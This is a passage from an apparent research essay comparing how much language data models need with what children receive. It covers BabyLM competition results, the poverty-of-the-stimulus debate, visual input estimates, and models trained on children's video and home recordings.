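It still beat every new entrant in the Strict track. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports an average score on the language tests and another for human-likeness for the 32 models in the 2025 competition. (Charpentier had become an organizer by then.) The table compares the winners with the organizers' models.

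| Model | Track | Language tests | Human-likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Diffusion (winner, language) | Strict | 58.4 | 12.6 |
| CLASS-IT (winner, human-likeness) | Strict | 52.9 | 20.4 |
| GPT-BERT, equal mix of tasks | Strict | 62.7 | 24.2 |
| GPT-2 | Strict | 55.4 | 17.1 |
| AMLM-Hard-Decay (winner, language) | Strict-Small | 58.3 | 8.4 |
| MoEP (winner, human-likeness) | Strict-Small | 53.2 | 31.5 |
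| GPT-BERT, equal mix of tasks | Strict-Small | 57.3 | 13.4 |

In the Strict track, GPT-BERT also beat GPT-2 by seven points on the language tests, although both made ten passes through the same corpus. So its advantage doesn't come only from repetition. Some of it may come from careful tuning, because the organizers kept GPT-2's training deliberately simple.

New entrants did better in Strict-Small, where AMLM-Hard-Decay beat GPT-BERT by one point. AMLM-Hard-Decay is a masked model that more often hides tokens that are hard to predict than easy ones. Simple Diffusion, which won the Strict language award, also learns by restoring hidden text. In all three years, the best results came from changes to the training task or the model's design.

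The human-likeness scores are harder to interpret. MoEP, which sends each token through only some parts of the model, had the highest score of any model after training on a tenth of the Strict limit. The score averages several correlations with human behaviour, some of them weak, and models' fit to reading times did not clearly improve as they trained on more words. MoEP's lead may be due as much to how human-likeness was measured as to the model itself.

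The link between computing and scores also weakened in 2025. Charpentier and colleagues found a positive correlation only in a track where models learned from a teacher. They take this as a sign that good methods can make up for less computing. That may be true, but the new limit had also removed the most extreme differences in computing between teams, which would weaken any correlation. Teams also reported their own computing figures. In Strict-Small, these seem to span about ten orders of magnitude, which is too wide a range for models of this size, so some teams probably used different units.

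The limit has probably lowered the top grammar scores. On 6 May 2026, the best English score on that year's leaderboard was 80.75%, according to Wasserman and Beauchemin, compared with GPT-BERT's 86.1% in 2024. But the deadline was still months away, and the supplied corpus had also changed.

### Copying childhood

Many teams have tried to make a model's training more like a child's experience, mostly without success.

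The most popular idea is a curriculum, which trains the model on easy text first and harder text later. In 2023, 13 of the 31 teams tried one. They ranked text by sentence length, word frequency, grammatical complexity and several other measures, but few clearly beat training on text in random order. One team systematically tested many kinds of curriculum, found no widespread improvement, and won a prize for the negative result.

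Curricula were again the most common approach in 2025. Letting the model's own progress determine what it trained on did help, for instance by choosing the passages on which its predictions were most uncertain. In one such study, the gain came from grouping together examples that had a similar influence on the model's predictions, and it didn't matter whether training went from easy to hard or the reverse.

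Speech addressed to children has made no consistent difference either. Bazin and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-2 got the same BLiMP score whether it was trained on 4.3 million words of conversations with children or the same amount of Wikipedia. In the 2024 winner's training corpus, only about 19% of the words were transcribed speech and 10% came from conversations with children. The team that won the Strict-Small language award in 2025 used no conversations with children.

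Bazin and colleagues take this as evidence that models and children learn differently. They argue that if a model learned like a child, more childlike training data should change the outcome. But BLiMP mostly covers common constructions, which occur in almost any kind of English, so it may be a poor test of whether the kind of training data matters.

Adding pictures has not raised scores so far. In the competition's separate track for models that learn from text and images, no entrant beat the organizers' own models in 2024. The only entrant in 2025 scored 49.0 on the language tests, below the organizers' 55.8. These results don't show that images are useless, because the organizers supplied the pictures already processed by another program, which Charpentier and colleagues acknowledge may have held entrants back.

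### Dutch and Chinese

Until 2026 every official corpus was in English. That year the organizers added a track in which a model learns English, Dutch and Chinese from a total of 100 million words (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*). Entrants choose how much of each language to use. The organizers adjust the word counts with the byte premium, but the adjustment is small because the premium is 1.05 for Dutch and 0.99 for Chinese.

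One entrant, Qwenfant, ranked first in this track when its developers submitted it. In *Qwenfant*, Edman and Fraser (2026) measured how each change they made affected the average score across the three languages.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Organizers' model | 38.9 |
| Edman and Fraser's starting point | 39.5 |
| Short passages joined into longer ones | 45.8 |
| Text shortened and translated by another model | 48.5 |
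| Larger model | 49.3 |
| Single characters as tokens | 50.2 |

The largest gain came from the simplest step, joining short passages in the corpus into blocks of 512 words. Many passages were extremely short, such as a single "Right.", so joining them gave the model more context. The gain appeared only on tests that allow further training on labelled examples. On tests without this training, scores fell by about two points in English and Dutch and hardly changed in Chinese. Qwenfant's lead over the organizers' model also shrank from 11 points to 6.5 once the average included a set of hidden tests.

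A separate competition in July 2026 was entirely in Chinese. It allowed 102 million words of training text and any number of passes over them, but entrants could not start from an existing model or train theirs to copy one's predictions. In *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge*, Song, Qian and colleagues (2026) ranked 18 teams by their average score on tests of language understanding, knowledge of Chinese characters, and how well the model's internal activity predicted brain scans of people reading or listening.

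The character tests also use minimal pairs. In one pair, the true sentence is that 交 and 郊 sound exactly alike (both are *jiāo*), and the false one is that 交 and 销 (*xiāo*) do.

The winner, BabyDragon, scored 91.6 on the character tests, ten points ahead of the next team. Its developers had added 6.8 million words of facts about pronunciation, character structure and grammar to the corpus, and trained the model to predict pronunciations as well as missing words. The model did more than memorize pronunciations, because it also did well on pairs of characters that the added facts did not cover. Its results on character structure depended much more on whether the added facts contained the answer. Without the character tests, BabyDragon would have come fourth.

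The language understanding scores may be a poor measure of what the models learned from their training corpora. The best entrant scored 61.0, higher than the 57.8 of a small Qwen3 model, whose family trained on 36 trillion tokens. A tiny model that the organizers had trained on the competition corpus scored 57.7. Qwen3 probably learned more about Chinese than the tiny model did, since its corpus was hundreds of thousands of times larger. Six of the eight tasks involve further training on labelled examples, up to 53,000 for a single task, and this may hide much of the difference.

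### Help from larger models

A model that learns from another model also benefits from all the text the other was trained on. In 2025 the BabyLM organizers set up a track for this kind of learning, partly because children learn through conversation with people who already know the language. A student model could learn from a teacher such as the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The student could receive at most 100 million words, including any generated by the teacher, and could generate at most 100 million of its own.

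The organizers' example worked in 20 rounds. In each round, the student continued a passage, the teacher rewrote the continuation to make it more grammatical, coherent and relevant, and the student trained on the corrected version and learned to prefer it to its own. In the winning entry, the student wrote the rest of a story, and the teacher, Llama, only scored it for readability, coherence and creativity.

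None of these students beat the best models in the Strict track. In 2026 the organizers closed the teacher track, which had attracted few entrants, and allowed teachers in the main tracks instead.

The corpus behind the Llama 3 models was more than 100,000 times the student's limit, and none of it counts. The rules on such help have changed over the years:

| Year | Help allowed in the main tracks | What counts towards the limit |
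|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Helper models trained on the supplied corpus | The supplied corpus |
| 2024 | Any text, including text written by a model | The words in that text |
| 2026 | Teachers from an approved list | The words the teacher writes for the student |

The 2026 rules make one exception. If the student is trained on the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token, the teacher's entire training corpus counts toward the word limit, which in practice rules out this method. These probabilities carry far more information than a single chosen word. But training on ordinary text from a teacher also transfers some of what the teacher has learned, only more slowly.

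Qwenfant shows how this can happen within the rules. Edman and Fraser had a model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family shorten the English corpus to less than a third of its original length, removing fillers such as "uh" and "you know". The model then translated the result into Dutch and Chinese. Only the words in the new versions count towards the limit, not those in the longer original or in the far larger corpus from which Qwen2.5 had learned to summarize and translate.

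Text written by other language models seems to have made only a modest difference to scores so far. Summaries and translations of this kind added 2.7 of Qwenfant's 11 points. A third of GPT-BERT's corpus in 2024 came from Cosmopedia, a collection of textbooks, stories and articles written by a language model. When Charpentier and Samuel trained the 10-million-word version on the supplied BabyLM corpus alone, its BLiMP score fell by only 0.2 points, though its EWoK score fell by 2. With Cosmopedia alone, the BLiMP score fell by 7.1 points. The high grammar scores therefore don't depend on model-written text. Entrants in 2025 likewise found that such text helped most when they mixed it with human writing.

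The teacher model's training data arguably shouldn't count toward the student model's total. Children also learn from people who have encountered far more language than they have, and nobody adds the parents' words to the child's count. But two typical 40-year-olds have heard and read about 1.4 billion words between them, while the teacher model was trained on about 8,000 times as many.

Whether the omission matters depends on the question. The student's own word count is the right one for studying how much a learner can get out of 100 million words, provided we remember who prepared them. But to judge whether someone could build the model if only 100 million words existed, we also have to count the teacher's corpus, because a language with that little text may have no fluent model to act as the teacher.

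## Which abilities take more text than a child gets?

Models learn most common English grammar from about 10 million words, roughly what a child in an average American home has heard by 18 months. Some rare constructions take more than ten times as many. Learning a task from a prompt, or using common sense, seems to take billions of words.

### Grammar early, common sense late

*When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues, 2020) provided the first broad set of learning curves. It compared versions of RoBERTa, a masked model much like BERT, trained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million, 1 billion and about 30 billion words.

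| Ability | When models improved |
|---|---|
| Parts of speech and sentence structure | 90% of the improvement by about 10 million words |
| Agreement, as in "the dogs bark" | Nearly all between 1 and 10 million words |
| Questions with "who" or "what" | 90% between 1 and 100 million words |
| Language understanding (SuperGLUE) | Fastest after 1 billion words, and mostly still rising at 30 billion |
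| Common sense | Only between 1 and 30 billion words |
| Fine points of words such as "at least" | Never learned reliably |

The common-sense test is to work out what a pronoun refers to. In "The ladder wouldn't go in the van because it was too long", "it" could grammatically refer to either the ladder or the van, and only knowledge of ladders and vans shows which one is meant.

Some of the early high grammar scores show only that a model's internal activity contains grammatical information, not that the model uses it. To test for parts of speech and sentence structure, Zhang and colleagues froze each model and trained a small program to predict the answer from that activity. In an earlier experiment, the same models needed orders of magnitude more text before they relied on grammatical features when generalizing, rather than on surface ones such as which word comes first.

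The first BabyLM Challenge tested for this too, on a scale from −1 (the model always relies on surface features) to 1 (it always relies on grammatical ones). The winner, ELC-BERT, scored −0.01 after training on 10 million words and 0.10 after 100 million, according to Bazin and colleagues. Most other entrants scored below zero.

The late rise in language understanding may be partly due to longer training. In experiments with T5, training on about 500 million words, repeated until the model had processed 34 billion tokens, gave similar results to training on the same amount of text without repetition. So models may need to process billions of words to do well on such tasks, but not necessarily billions of different words.

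### The recorded words of 20 families

RoBERTa's smaller versions learned from Wikipedia and self-published books, which are unlike the speech toddlers hear. Feng and colleagues instead used transcripts of home videos filmed from the point of view of children aged 6 to 36 months in 20 English-speaking families. They trained a separate GPT-2 model on each family's speech, and others on mixtures of the families' speech.

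| Training text | Tokens | Grammar (%) | World knowledge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One family, average of 20 | 142,000 | 55.2 | 50.2 |
| The largest family | 726,000 | 58.1 | 50.1 |
| A sample from all 20 families | 734,000 | 56.6 | 50.3 |
| Everything from all 20 families | 2.8 million | 67.1 | 50.1 |

The grammar test, Zorro, uses minimal pairs made of words that children often hear. The world-knowledge test is EWoK. Guessing would score 50% on both tests.

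An average child hears 142,000 words in about a week and 2.8 million in about five months. Grammar scores rise even on this little text, which is remarkable. World knowledge scores stay flat, which is less surprising because five months of household talk is unlikely to teach a listener much about the world.

Feng and colleagues also trained models on 10 to 200 million tokens of invented conversations between children and caregivers, written by GPT-4. This time all the scores rose steadily, including those for world knowledge. The researchers suggest that the invented conversations cover more varied subjects than real ones. Quantity could also explain the rise, because even the smallest invented corpus was more than three times as large as all the families' speech combined.

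Models trained on similar amounts of speech from different families differed by several points in their scores. Feng and colleagues tested 175 features of the transcripts to find the cause, and the variety of word sequences and the amount of speech from both child and caregiver were among the best predictors. But with only 25 datasets, some of the features would correlate strongly with the scores by chance. The models were also no better than word frequency at predicting when children begin to say a word.

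### The poverty of the stimulus

Common grammar is not what nativists and their opponents mainly argue about. The linguist Noam Chomsky's argument from the poverty of the stimulus concerns rules for which children hear very little evidence. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A child learning a rule of grammar has to choose among several possible rules.
2. The speech the child hears fits more than one of them.
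3. Children nevertheless settle on the same, correct rule.
4. A learner with no inborn leaning towards that rule could not do this reliably.
5. Children must therefore be born with such a leaning, and it must be specific to language.

The standard example is the yes/no question, as when "The dog can sleep" becomes "Can the dog sleep?" A child could conclude that the first auxiliary verb (a word such as "can", "is" or "has") moves to the front, or that the auxiliary of the main clause does. The two rules give different results only in sentences such as "The dog that has eaten can sleep". Moving the main auxiliary gives "Can the dog that has eaten sleep?", while moving the first gives the ungrammatical "Has the dog that eaten can sleep?", a mistake children almost never make.

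In one count, fewer than 0.1% of sentences addressed to children settled which rule is right. A child who hears 6.7 million words a year, at five words a sentence, would still hear up to about 1,300 such sentences a year. Whether that is too few depends on the learner, which is why researchers turned to language models.

### Testing rare constructions

Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues (2023), in *How poor is the stimulus?*, trained two kinds of neural network with no built-in grammar on 8.5 million words that adults had said to children. One was a transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the other was an LSTM, an older design that reads one word at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has read.

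For each test sentence, the networks chose from six possible questions. Each question put one of two auxiliaries at the front and deleted the first auxiliary, the main one or neither. Two of the six moved the auxiliary according to the main-clause rule, so random choice would pick one of these a third of the time. The transformer picked one of them 27% of the time and the LSTM 26%. The most common choice had the form "Has the dog that has eaten sleep?"

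In a second experiment, the networks learned from 10,870 examples to turn statements into questions. They nearly always began ordinary questions with the right word, but when a rule based on word order and one based on sentence structure gave different results, they followed word order more often. With some pairs of auxiliaries, they usually chose the same word regardless of its position, so they had partly learned habits about particular words rather than a general rule.

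Yedetore and colleagues conclude that learning this rule from text alone probably requires a built-in preference for hierarchical structure. But by four and a half, an average child has heard about 30 million words, three and a half times as many as their networks were trained on. In a 1987 experiment, children younger than about four and a half got 38% of questions that depend on the rule right, while older children got 80% right.

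Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, tested models on 10 to 100 million words, mostly from speech in the smaller corpora. Their benchmark, PoSH-Bench, has 4,500 minimal pairs covering yes/no questions and three other constructions:

- **Islands** are parts of a sentence that a question word cannot come from. "She laughed after thanking Tom" can't become "Who did she laugh after thanking?"
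- **Reflexives** must refer to someone nearby. In "The girl said the boy hurt himself", "herself" would be wrong.
- **"Wanna"** can replace "want to" in "Who do you want to meet?" but not in "Who do you want to sing?"

The table gives the percentage of pairs that transformers got right. The last column is for the original GPT-2, which has the same design as most of these models but learned from 40 gigabytes of web text, or roughly 7 billion words.

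| Construction | 10 million words | 30 million | 50 million | 100 million | About 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | 68 | 79 | 76 | 82 | 95 |
| "Wanna" | 65 | 62 | 75 | 92 | 44 |
| Reflexives | 53 | 57 | 62 | 73 | 78 |
| Yes/no questions | 55 | 53 | 54 | 52 | 79 |

Accuracy on yes/no questions stayed close to chance with up to 100 million words of training text, so the failure that Yedetore and colleagues found was not just due to a small corpus. Accuracy on the other three constructions improved. GPT-2 probably did badly on "wanna" because people seldom write it. A much larger recent model, GPT-5.4, scored above 90% on all the constructions.

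Yang and colleagues also removed the sentences that directly show which rule is right and retrained the models. Scores did not consistently fall. After 10 million words, the average was 64% without those sentences and 60% with them. The models must have learned mainly from indirect evidence, such as related constructions. This poses a problem for nativists, who argue from the shortage of direct evidence.

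But some of these scores may not reflect grammar at all. On "wanna", a program that considers only five words at a time did as well as the transformer after 10 million words. The word combinations in the pairs evidently contain clues that a model can use without learning the rule.

Lan, Chemla and Katzir chose harder cases in *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus* (2024). "Which letter did you burn without reading?" is grammatical, although neither "burn" nor "reading" is followed by an object. Linguists call the second missing object a parasitic gap because it depends on the first. If "burn" has its own object, as in "Which letter did you burn the envelope without reading?", the sentence is ungrammatical. In a related construction, a question word has to apply to both halves of a pair, so "Which film did you watch and review?" is grammatical but "Which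 film did you watch and review the book?" is not.

Lan and colleagues tested the two networks that Yedetore and colleagues had trained, along with larger models. On parasitic gaps, the transformer got 31% of pairs right and the LSTM got 49%. On the related construction, the transformer got 69% and the LSTM got 21%. The scores vary widely and fall on both sides of 50%, which suggests that neither network had learned the rule.

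Lan and colleagues tested whether the networks had failed because they were unable to learn such rules from any text. They added extra examples of both constructions to one model's training text, and its performance improved considerably. They tentatively conclude that the original text contained too little evidence, which supports step 2 of the argument.

### Do models undercut the argument?

Steven Piantadosi argued in 2023 that modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language. Bazin and colleagues list Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald (2025) among others who think models undercut the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument. The reasoning is that these models have no built-in grammar but produce fluent, grammatical text, so a general-purpose learner can evidently learn grammar from examples.

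Bazin and colleagues reply that the models that do this consistently well were trained on more text than any person encounters. They don't take the weaker results of models trained on human amounts of text as evidence for inborn grammar, and they think those models haven't shown whether children could learn syntax without a language-specific bias.

That seems right for the argument as a whole, but the results differ between constructions. For islands, models trained on a child's amount of text, without the decisive examples, did well above chance, which weakens step 4. For yes/no questions, no model limited to a human amount of text has come close to succeeding in these tests. That failure doesn't show that children have inborn grammar, because the models also lacked much else that children have.

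### Minimal pairs and children's answers

Children's scores and models' scores come from different kinds of test. In the 1987 experiment, children had to produce the question themselves, and they could hardly have got it right by guessing. A model judging minimal pairs gets half of them right by guessing. If we assume that a model either knows the answer or guesses, then:

$$\text{share known} = 2 \times \text{share right} - 1$$

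By this formula, a model that gets 55% of pairs right would get only 10% right without lucky guesses. The younger children's 38% is therefore probably better than the model's 55%. The formula is crude, since a model can also be systematically wrong, but it shows why the two percentages can't be compared directly.

The networks that failed to pick the correct yes/no question from six options scored above 90% on most of the grammar in Zorro, a test that uses pairs of sentences. Yes/no questions may be harder than the rest of Zorro, or picking one sentence from six may be a stricter test than picking one from two.

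Bazin and colleagues also discuss some critics' objection that people can judge a sentence on its own, so giving models a second sentence to compare it with holds them to a lower standard. Defenders answer that the probability of a sentence depends mostly on its meaning, so comparing two sentences with nearly the same meaning is a way to isolate the grammar.

Children's scores also vary greatly with age, a difference that comparing models only with adults would miss. On reflexives, Yang and colleagues cite 57.5% for children just over four and 89.4% for those just over six, who have heard about 40 million words. The models scored 62% after 50 million words, much closer to the younger group.

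### Learning from a prompt

Large models can continue the pattern of a new task from a few examples in a prompt, without any change to their parameters. This is called in-context learning, and it is one of their most useful abilities. Charpentier and colleagues found that BabyLM models could not do it reliably.

A 2022 study by Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads, small parts of a network that help it copy a pattern, formed only after a model had processed 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. If a rare name such as "Zanfeld" has already appeared in a text and the model now reads "Zan", an induction head finds the earlier "Zan" and makes "feld", the token that followed it, more likely. This works for any pair of tokens, even ones the model had not encountered together before that text.

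Even the lower figure is more than the roughly 2 billion tokens a typical reader meets in 80 years. Yet a five-year-old who has heard about 34 million words can learn a new board game from an explanation. The threshold counts all tokens processed, including any repeats, and it may not be fixed, because a different training method might produce such heads sooner.

Models trained on a human-sized amount of text also do poorly at pragmatics, the part of meaning that depends on what a speaker can be expected to say. If someone asks where the milk is, for example, "in a building" may be a true answer, but it is unhelpful. Askari and colleagues (2025) tested whether small models could tell cooperative remarks from ones that broke such expectations. Charpentier and colleagues report that the models improved with scale, but that those trained on 100 million words were still well behind children.

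### Small gaps and large ones

The table compares how many words models needed for four abilities with how many words people had met by an age when they had similar abilities. For common sense, the range for models is 30 billion to 130 billion words. RoBERTa was still improving at 30 billion words, and T5, whose corpus had 130 billion, nearly matched people on SuperGLUE.

| Ability | Words for models | Words for people | Model ÷ person |
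|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | about 10 million | 30 million (age 4½) | below 1 |
| Yes/no questions with two auxiliaries | 100 million to 7 billion | 30 million (age 4½) | 3 to 230 |
| Learning a task from instructions or examples | 1.9 to 3.8 billion | 34 million (age 5) | 60 to 110 |
| Common sense and language understanding | 30 to 130 billion | 304 million (age 20) | 100 to 430 |

These ratios are rough, partly because the tests for models and people differ. People may also have needed only part of the language they had encountered, which would make the true ratios higher. Counting only distinct text could make the last ratio much lower, as the T5 experiment with repeated text suggests.

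The gap is small or absent for common grammar and probably largest for knowledge of how the world works. But even the largest ratio in the table is far below the exposure ratio of about 76,000 between a model trained on 30 trillion tokens and a typical 20-year-old.

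## Does what children see and do make up for the missing text?

Sight probably makes up for only a little of the missing text. A 12-year-old's eyes have sent the brain several times as much data as the largest disclosed text corpus holds, yet children born blind learn to talk with only a modest delay. Models trained on video from cameras worn by children can match some common nouns to pictures, but the video has not reduced the amount of text they need to learn grammar. Conversation and active exploration may matter more, but nobody has tested them properly.

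### How much the eyes take in

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave the best-known estimate in a 2024 lecture at Harvard. The two optic nerves have about 2 million fibres between them. LeCun assumed that each carries 10 bytes a second and that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours:

$$2 \times 10^6 \times 10 \times 16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \approx 1.15 \times 10^{15} \text{ bytes}$$

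A corpus of 10 trillion tokens, at two bytes each, takes up $2 \times 10^{13}$ bytes. By this count, a four-year-old has received 57 times as much data through the eyes as the corpus contains.

Ten bytes (80 bits) a second per optic nerve fibre is probably too high an estimate. Koch and colleagues recorded from guinea-pig retinas in 2006 and estimated that a human retina sends about 10 million bits a second through roughly a million fibres, or about 10 bits a second per fibre. The two eyes also see nearly the same scene, so the second may add only about a fifth to what the first sends. Meanwhile, training corpora have grown to as many as 40 trillion tokens.

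| | LeCun's figures | Updated figures |
|---|---|---|
| Data from both eyes, per second | 160 million bits | 12 million bits |
| Total by age 4 | 1,150 terabytes | 86 terabytes |
| Total by age 12 | 3,450 terabytes | 300 terabytes |
| Text corpus | 20 terabytes | 80 terabytes |
| Eyes ÷ text, age 4 | 57 | 1.1 |
| Eyes ÷ text, age 12 | 170 | 4 |

At about 4 bits of information per token, the 80 terabytes of text compress to 20, which raises the ratio of visual data to text at age 12 from 4 to 15. But this compares compressed text with visual data that the retina has only partly compressed. Much of that visual data is still repetitive, because a room looks almost the same from one second to the next.

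Anyone would learn more from a hundred million words of English than from ten minutes of watching someone eat breakfast, even though the words take up only about 600 megabytes and the ten minutes deliver about 900 at the updated rate. Seeing a cup can help a child work out what "cup" means, but sight helps little with "although" or the order of words in a question.

The choice of unit can reverse the comparison. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay puts sensory input at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, far fewer than the 30 trillion in a text corpus. Many frontier models also train on images, so a fair comparison that counts what children see must also count those images.

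### Children who cannot see or hear

The AI researcher Steven Byrnes and the Dwarkesh Podcast essay both object that people born blind or deaf are as intelligent as anyone else. Byrnes estimates, from memory, that vision supplies more than 99% of the data reaching the brain. If so, a blind 12-year-old has received less than 3 terabytes through the other senses, a small fraction of the 80 terabytes in a large text corpus.

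Research on blind children's language mostly supports the objection. In a 2024 study, Erin Campbell, Marisa Casillas and Elika Bergelson compared the vocabularies of 40 blind children, whose average age was two, with those of thousands of sighted children. The blind children were about half a year behind on average, though they varied a great deal, and they knew much the same kinds of words.

That delay gives a rough idea of how much speech vision can replace. Suppose that a blind two-year-old knows as many words as a sighted child of 18 months, and that both live in average homes. The blind child has heard 13 million words and the sighted child 10 million:

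$$\frac{13 \text{ million}}{10 \text{ million}} \approx 1.3$$

On average, blind children needed about a third more speech to reach the same vocabulary as sighted children. This figure covers only early words, and some of the delay may have causes other than blindness. Even so, a factor of 1.3 is tiny compared with the ratio of a language model's exposure to a child's, which is in the tens of thousands.

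Blind children even learn words about seeing. Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman's 1985 book *Language and Experience* describes a blind three-year-old who used "look" to mean exploring with the hands. When someone told her to look up, she raised her hands and kept her head still. She must have worked out much of the word's meaning from how people used it, and from touch.

Deafness is a different test because it can cut a child off from language. Deaf children whose parents sign fluently learn sign language at about the same ages as hearing children learn speech. But most deaf children have hearing parents, and some get little usable language in their first years. Rachel Mayberry, Elizabeth Lock and Hena Kazmi reported in 2002 that deaf adults with this history did poorly in languages they learned later, whether signed or spoken. Deaf and hearing adults who had learned a signed or spoken language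 in infancy did well.

The deaf adults who struggled had grown up with normal eyesight, free movement and people around them, so none of this had made up for the missing language. Their case also weakens a further claim in the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, that deaf people become fully intelligent on far fewer than 200 million words. The essay offers no count of the signs a deaf person sees, and a child in a signing home may take in as much language as a hearing child does. Where deaf children really do get much less, many have lasting difficulties with language. (These children get language late as well as in small amounts, so their difficulties don't reveal how many words a child needs.)

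### Training on a child's own video

Researchers can train a model on what a child sees, instead of estimating how much children see. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this with 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The video covered about 1% of the child's waking hours in that period and yielded 600,000 frames and 37,500 utterances, such as "There's the bucket".

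Their model turns each frame and each utterance into a list of numbers, called a vector. Training makes the vectors of a frame and an utterance more alike if the two occurred together, and less alike if they did not. In one standard form, the loss for frame $i$ in a batch of $N$ pairs is:

$$L_i = -\log \frac{\exp(v_i \cdot u_i / \tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(v_i \cdot u_j / \tau)}$$

Here $v_i$ is the frame's vector, $u_i$ is the vector of its own utterance, and $\tau$ sets how strongly differences in similarity count. The loss is low when the frame's vector is more similar to the vector of its own utterance than to those of the other utterances in the batch. If "ball" is often said when a ball is in view, the word's vector gradually moves towards the vectors for pictures of balls. Psychologists call learning from such repeated pairings cross-situational learning.

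Vong and colleagues tested whether the model could match a word to one of four pictures, so guessing would score 25%. It chose correctly 62% of the time for 22 things from the child's surroundings. When they shuffled the training data so that utterances no longer matched frames, the score fell to 27%. CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, scored 67% on the same test. On 64 objects photographed against a white background, however, CLIP scored 99% and the child's model scored 35%. The child's model had learned what certain things looked like in one home, but much less about how they look in general.

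The result held when Vong and Lake (2025) repeated the experiment with about 500 hours of video from three children (*On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*). Models trained on each child's recordings learned to match words to pictures, although some children's recordings worked better than others'.

Much more video helps a model learn words, but only if its visual system is already well trained. In *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences*, Frank, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained models on 2,441 hours of video from 48 children. The best model picked the right photograph out of four for 82% of the words for common objects. But its visual system had already been trained on 1.7 billion internet images. At one image a second for 4,000 waking hours a year, a child would need 118 years to see that many. Models whose visual systems were trained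 only on the children's video scored far lower, so children may well have an advantage in learning to see as well as in learning to talk.

Most of the speech in the recordings did not help in learning what objects are called. An automatic rater classified only 10% of utterances as referring to something in the accompanying picture, though the true figure was probably about 16%, based on a check against human judgements. Training on only the utterances the rater picked out raised the best model's score from 82% to 89%, and removing them from the full set greatly lowered it.

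The children's learning also followed a different course from the models'. The video amounts to about seven months of waking life. One-year-olds have been awake for longer than that, but they recognize few of the test words and do worse than the best model. They then learn most of the words within about a year, while the models improve much more gradually as Frank and colleagues add data. Infants may spend their first year learning to see and to pick out words, and only later benefit from hearing the names of things.

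### Does video help with language itself?

Naming objects is only a small part of language. In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could also learn adjectives and sentence structure from 863 hours of children's video. On each set of data, they trained one kind of model to match pictures with text, as in the earlier studies, and another to write captions. Each test question had two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%.

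| Training material | Matching model (%) | Captioning model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Video from children's cameras | 54 | 51 |
| Video from adults' cameras | 51 | 49 |
| Instructional videos | 56 | 52 |
| Captioned photographs | 67 | 62 |
| Captioned photographs, three quarters of captions shuffled | 61 | 51 |

Lin and colleagues kept the amount of data roughly similar and attribute the differences to how well the words fit the pictures. That probably explains much of the difference, but it may not explain all of it, because the matching model did better with captioned photographs than with the children's video even when three quarters of the captions were on the wrong photographs. A correct caption describes the photograph in about ten words, while an utterance in the video averages five and may be no more informative than "Look at that!" Head cameras also produce more cluttered pictures than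 photographers do.

The most direct evidence on the missing text comes from tests without pictures. Lin and colleagues trained a text model on the transcripts alone, continued training it with the video, and tested it on grammar and word meanings before and after. The average score went from 72% to 71% for the matching model and from 59% to 55% for the captioning model. Adding pictures therefore did not reduce the amount of text the models needed, which agrees with the disappointing results of BabyLM's image track.

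These failures don't show that the pictures are useless to a child. The models looked at still frames or short clips, while children can connect a word with something that happened a minute ago or is about to happen. But by Lin and colleagues' tests, current training methods can't turn ten or eleven weeks of family life into much knowledge of language, with or without pictures of it. (That is about how long a small child takes to be awake for 863 hours, at 11 or 12 waking hours a day.)

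### A learner for each child

Head cameras record so little of a child's life that a model may have too little to learn from. The Hasson laboratory at Princeton avoided this problem by using the nearly continuous home recordings of eight children that Raviv and colleagues analysed. The laboratory trained a separate model on each child's recordings, in the order the child heard them.

The program gets no text and no list of speech sounds:

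1. An encoder divides the sound into 20-millisecond pieces and sorts them into 512 categories that it develops itself.
2. A decoder learns to predict which category comes next.
3. When the decoder can reliably predict the sequence of sounds in a word, the researchers count the word as learned.
4. At the end of each day, the program goes over that day's speech and earlier speech again, favouring recent days.

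After training on 24 months of recordings from one child, given the pseudonym Coral, the program could distinguish 38 of the 39 speech sounds of English. It also learned nearly all of 649 common words on a standard checklist, at close to the pace that Coral came to understand them. Across the eight children, the programs reached each stage of vocabulary growth within 22 days of the child on average.

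That match is less impressive than it looks. Raviv and colleagues partly built in the timing by choosing several settings for each program from the child's own vocabulary record, including the age at which the child understood 50 words. They also counted a child's word as learned when parents reported that the child understood it, while the program only had to predict the word's sounds, not link them to a meaning. The researchers also made the speech easier to learn from by replacing the noisy recordings with a clear synthetic voice.

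The programs also needed a lot of repetition. Coral's home supplied about 10 million words a year. With five or fewer passes over the speech, the program struggled to learn any words, and it needed about 25 to 30 passes to match the child. Counting repeats, it processed 250 to 300 million words a year, roughly what a typical 20-year-old has heard and read in a lifetime.

Children may replay their day as well, especially during sleep. But by 14 months the program was receiving eight hours of speech a day. To go over that much another 24 times in the remaining 16 hours, a child's brain would have to replay it at 12 times normal speed:

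$$\frac{24 \times 8}{16} = 12$$

Even so, the experiment suggests that a child's surroundings contain enough speech for a program to pick out thousands of words by their sound, without pictures or social interaction. With only 30% of the daily recordings, however, Coral's program learned just 80 of the 649 words, and with 10% it learned none, although a real child who heard that little speech would still learn to talk.

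### Is speech to children better training text?

Parents may also give children unusually good data. They use short sentences, repeat themselves and talk about what is going on, so each word might be as useful for learning as many words of web text.

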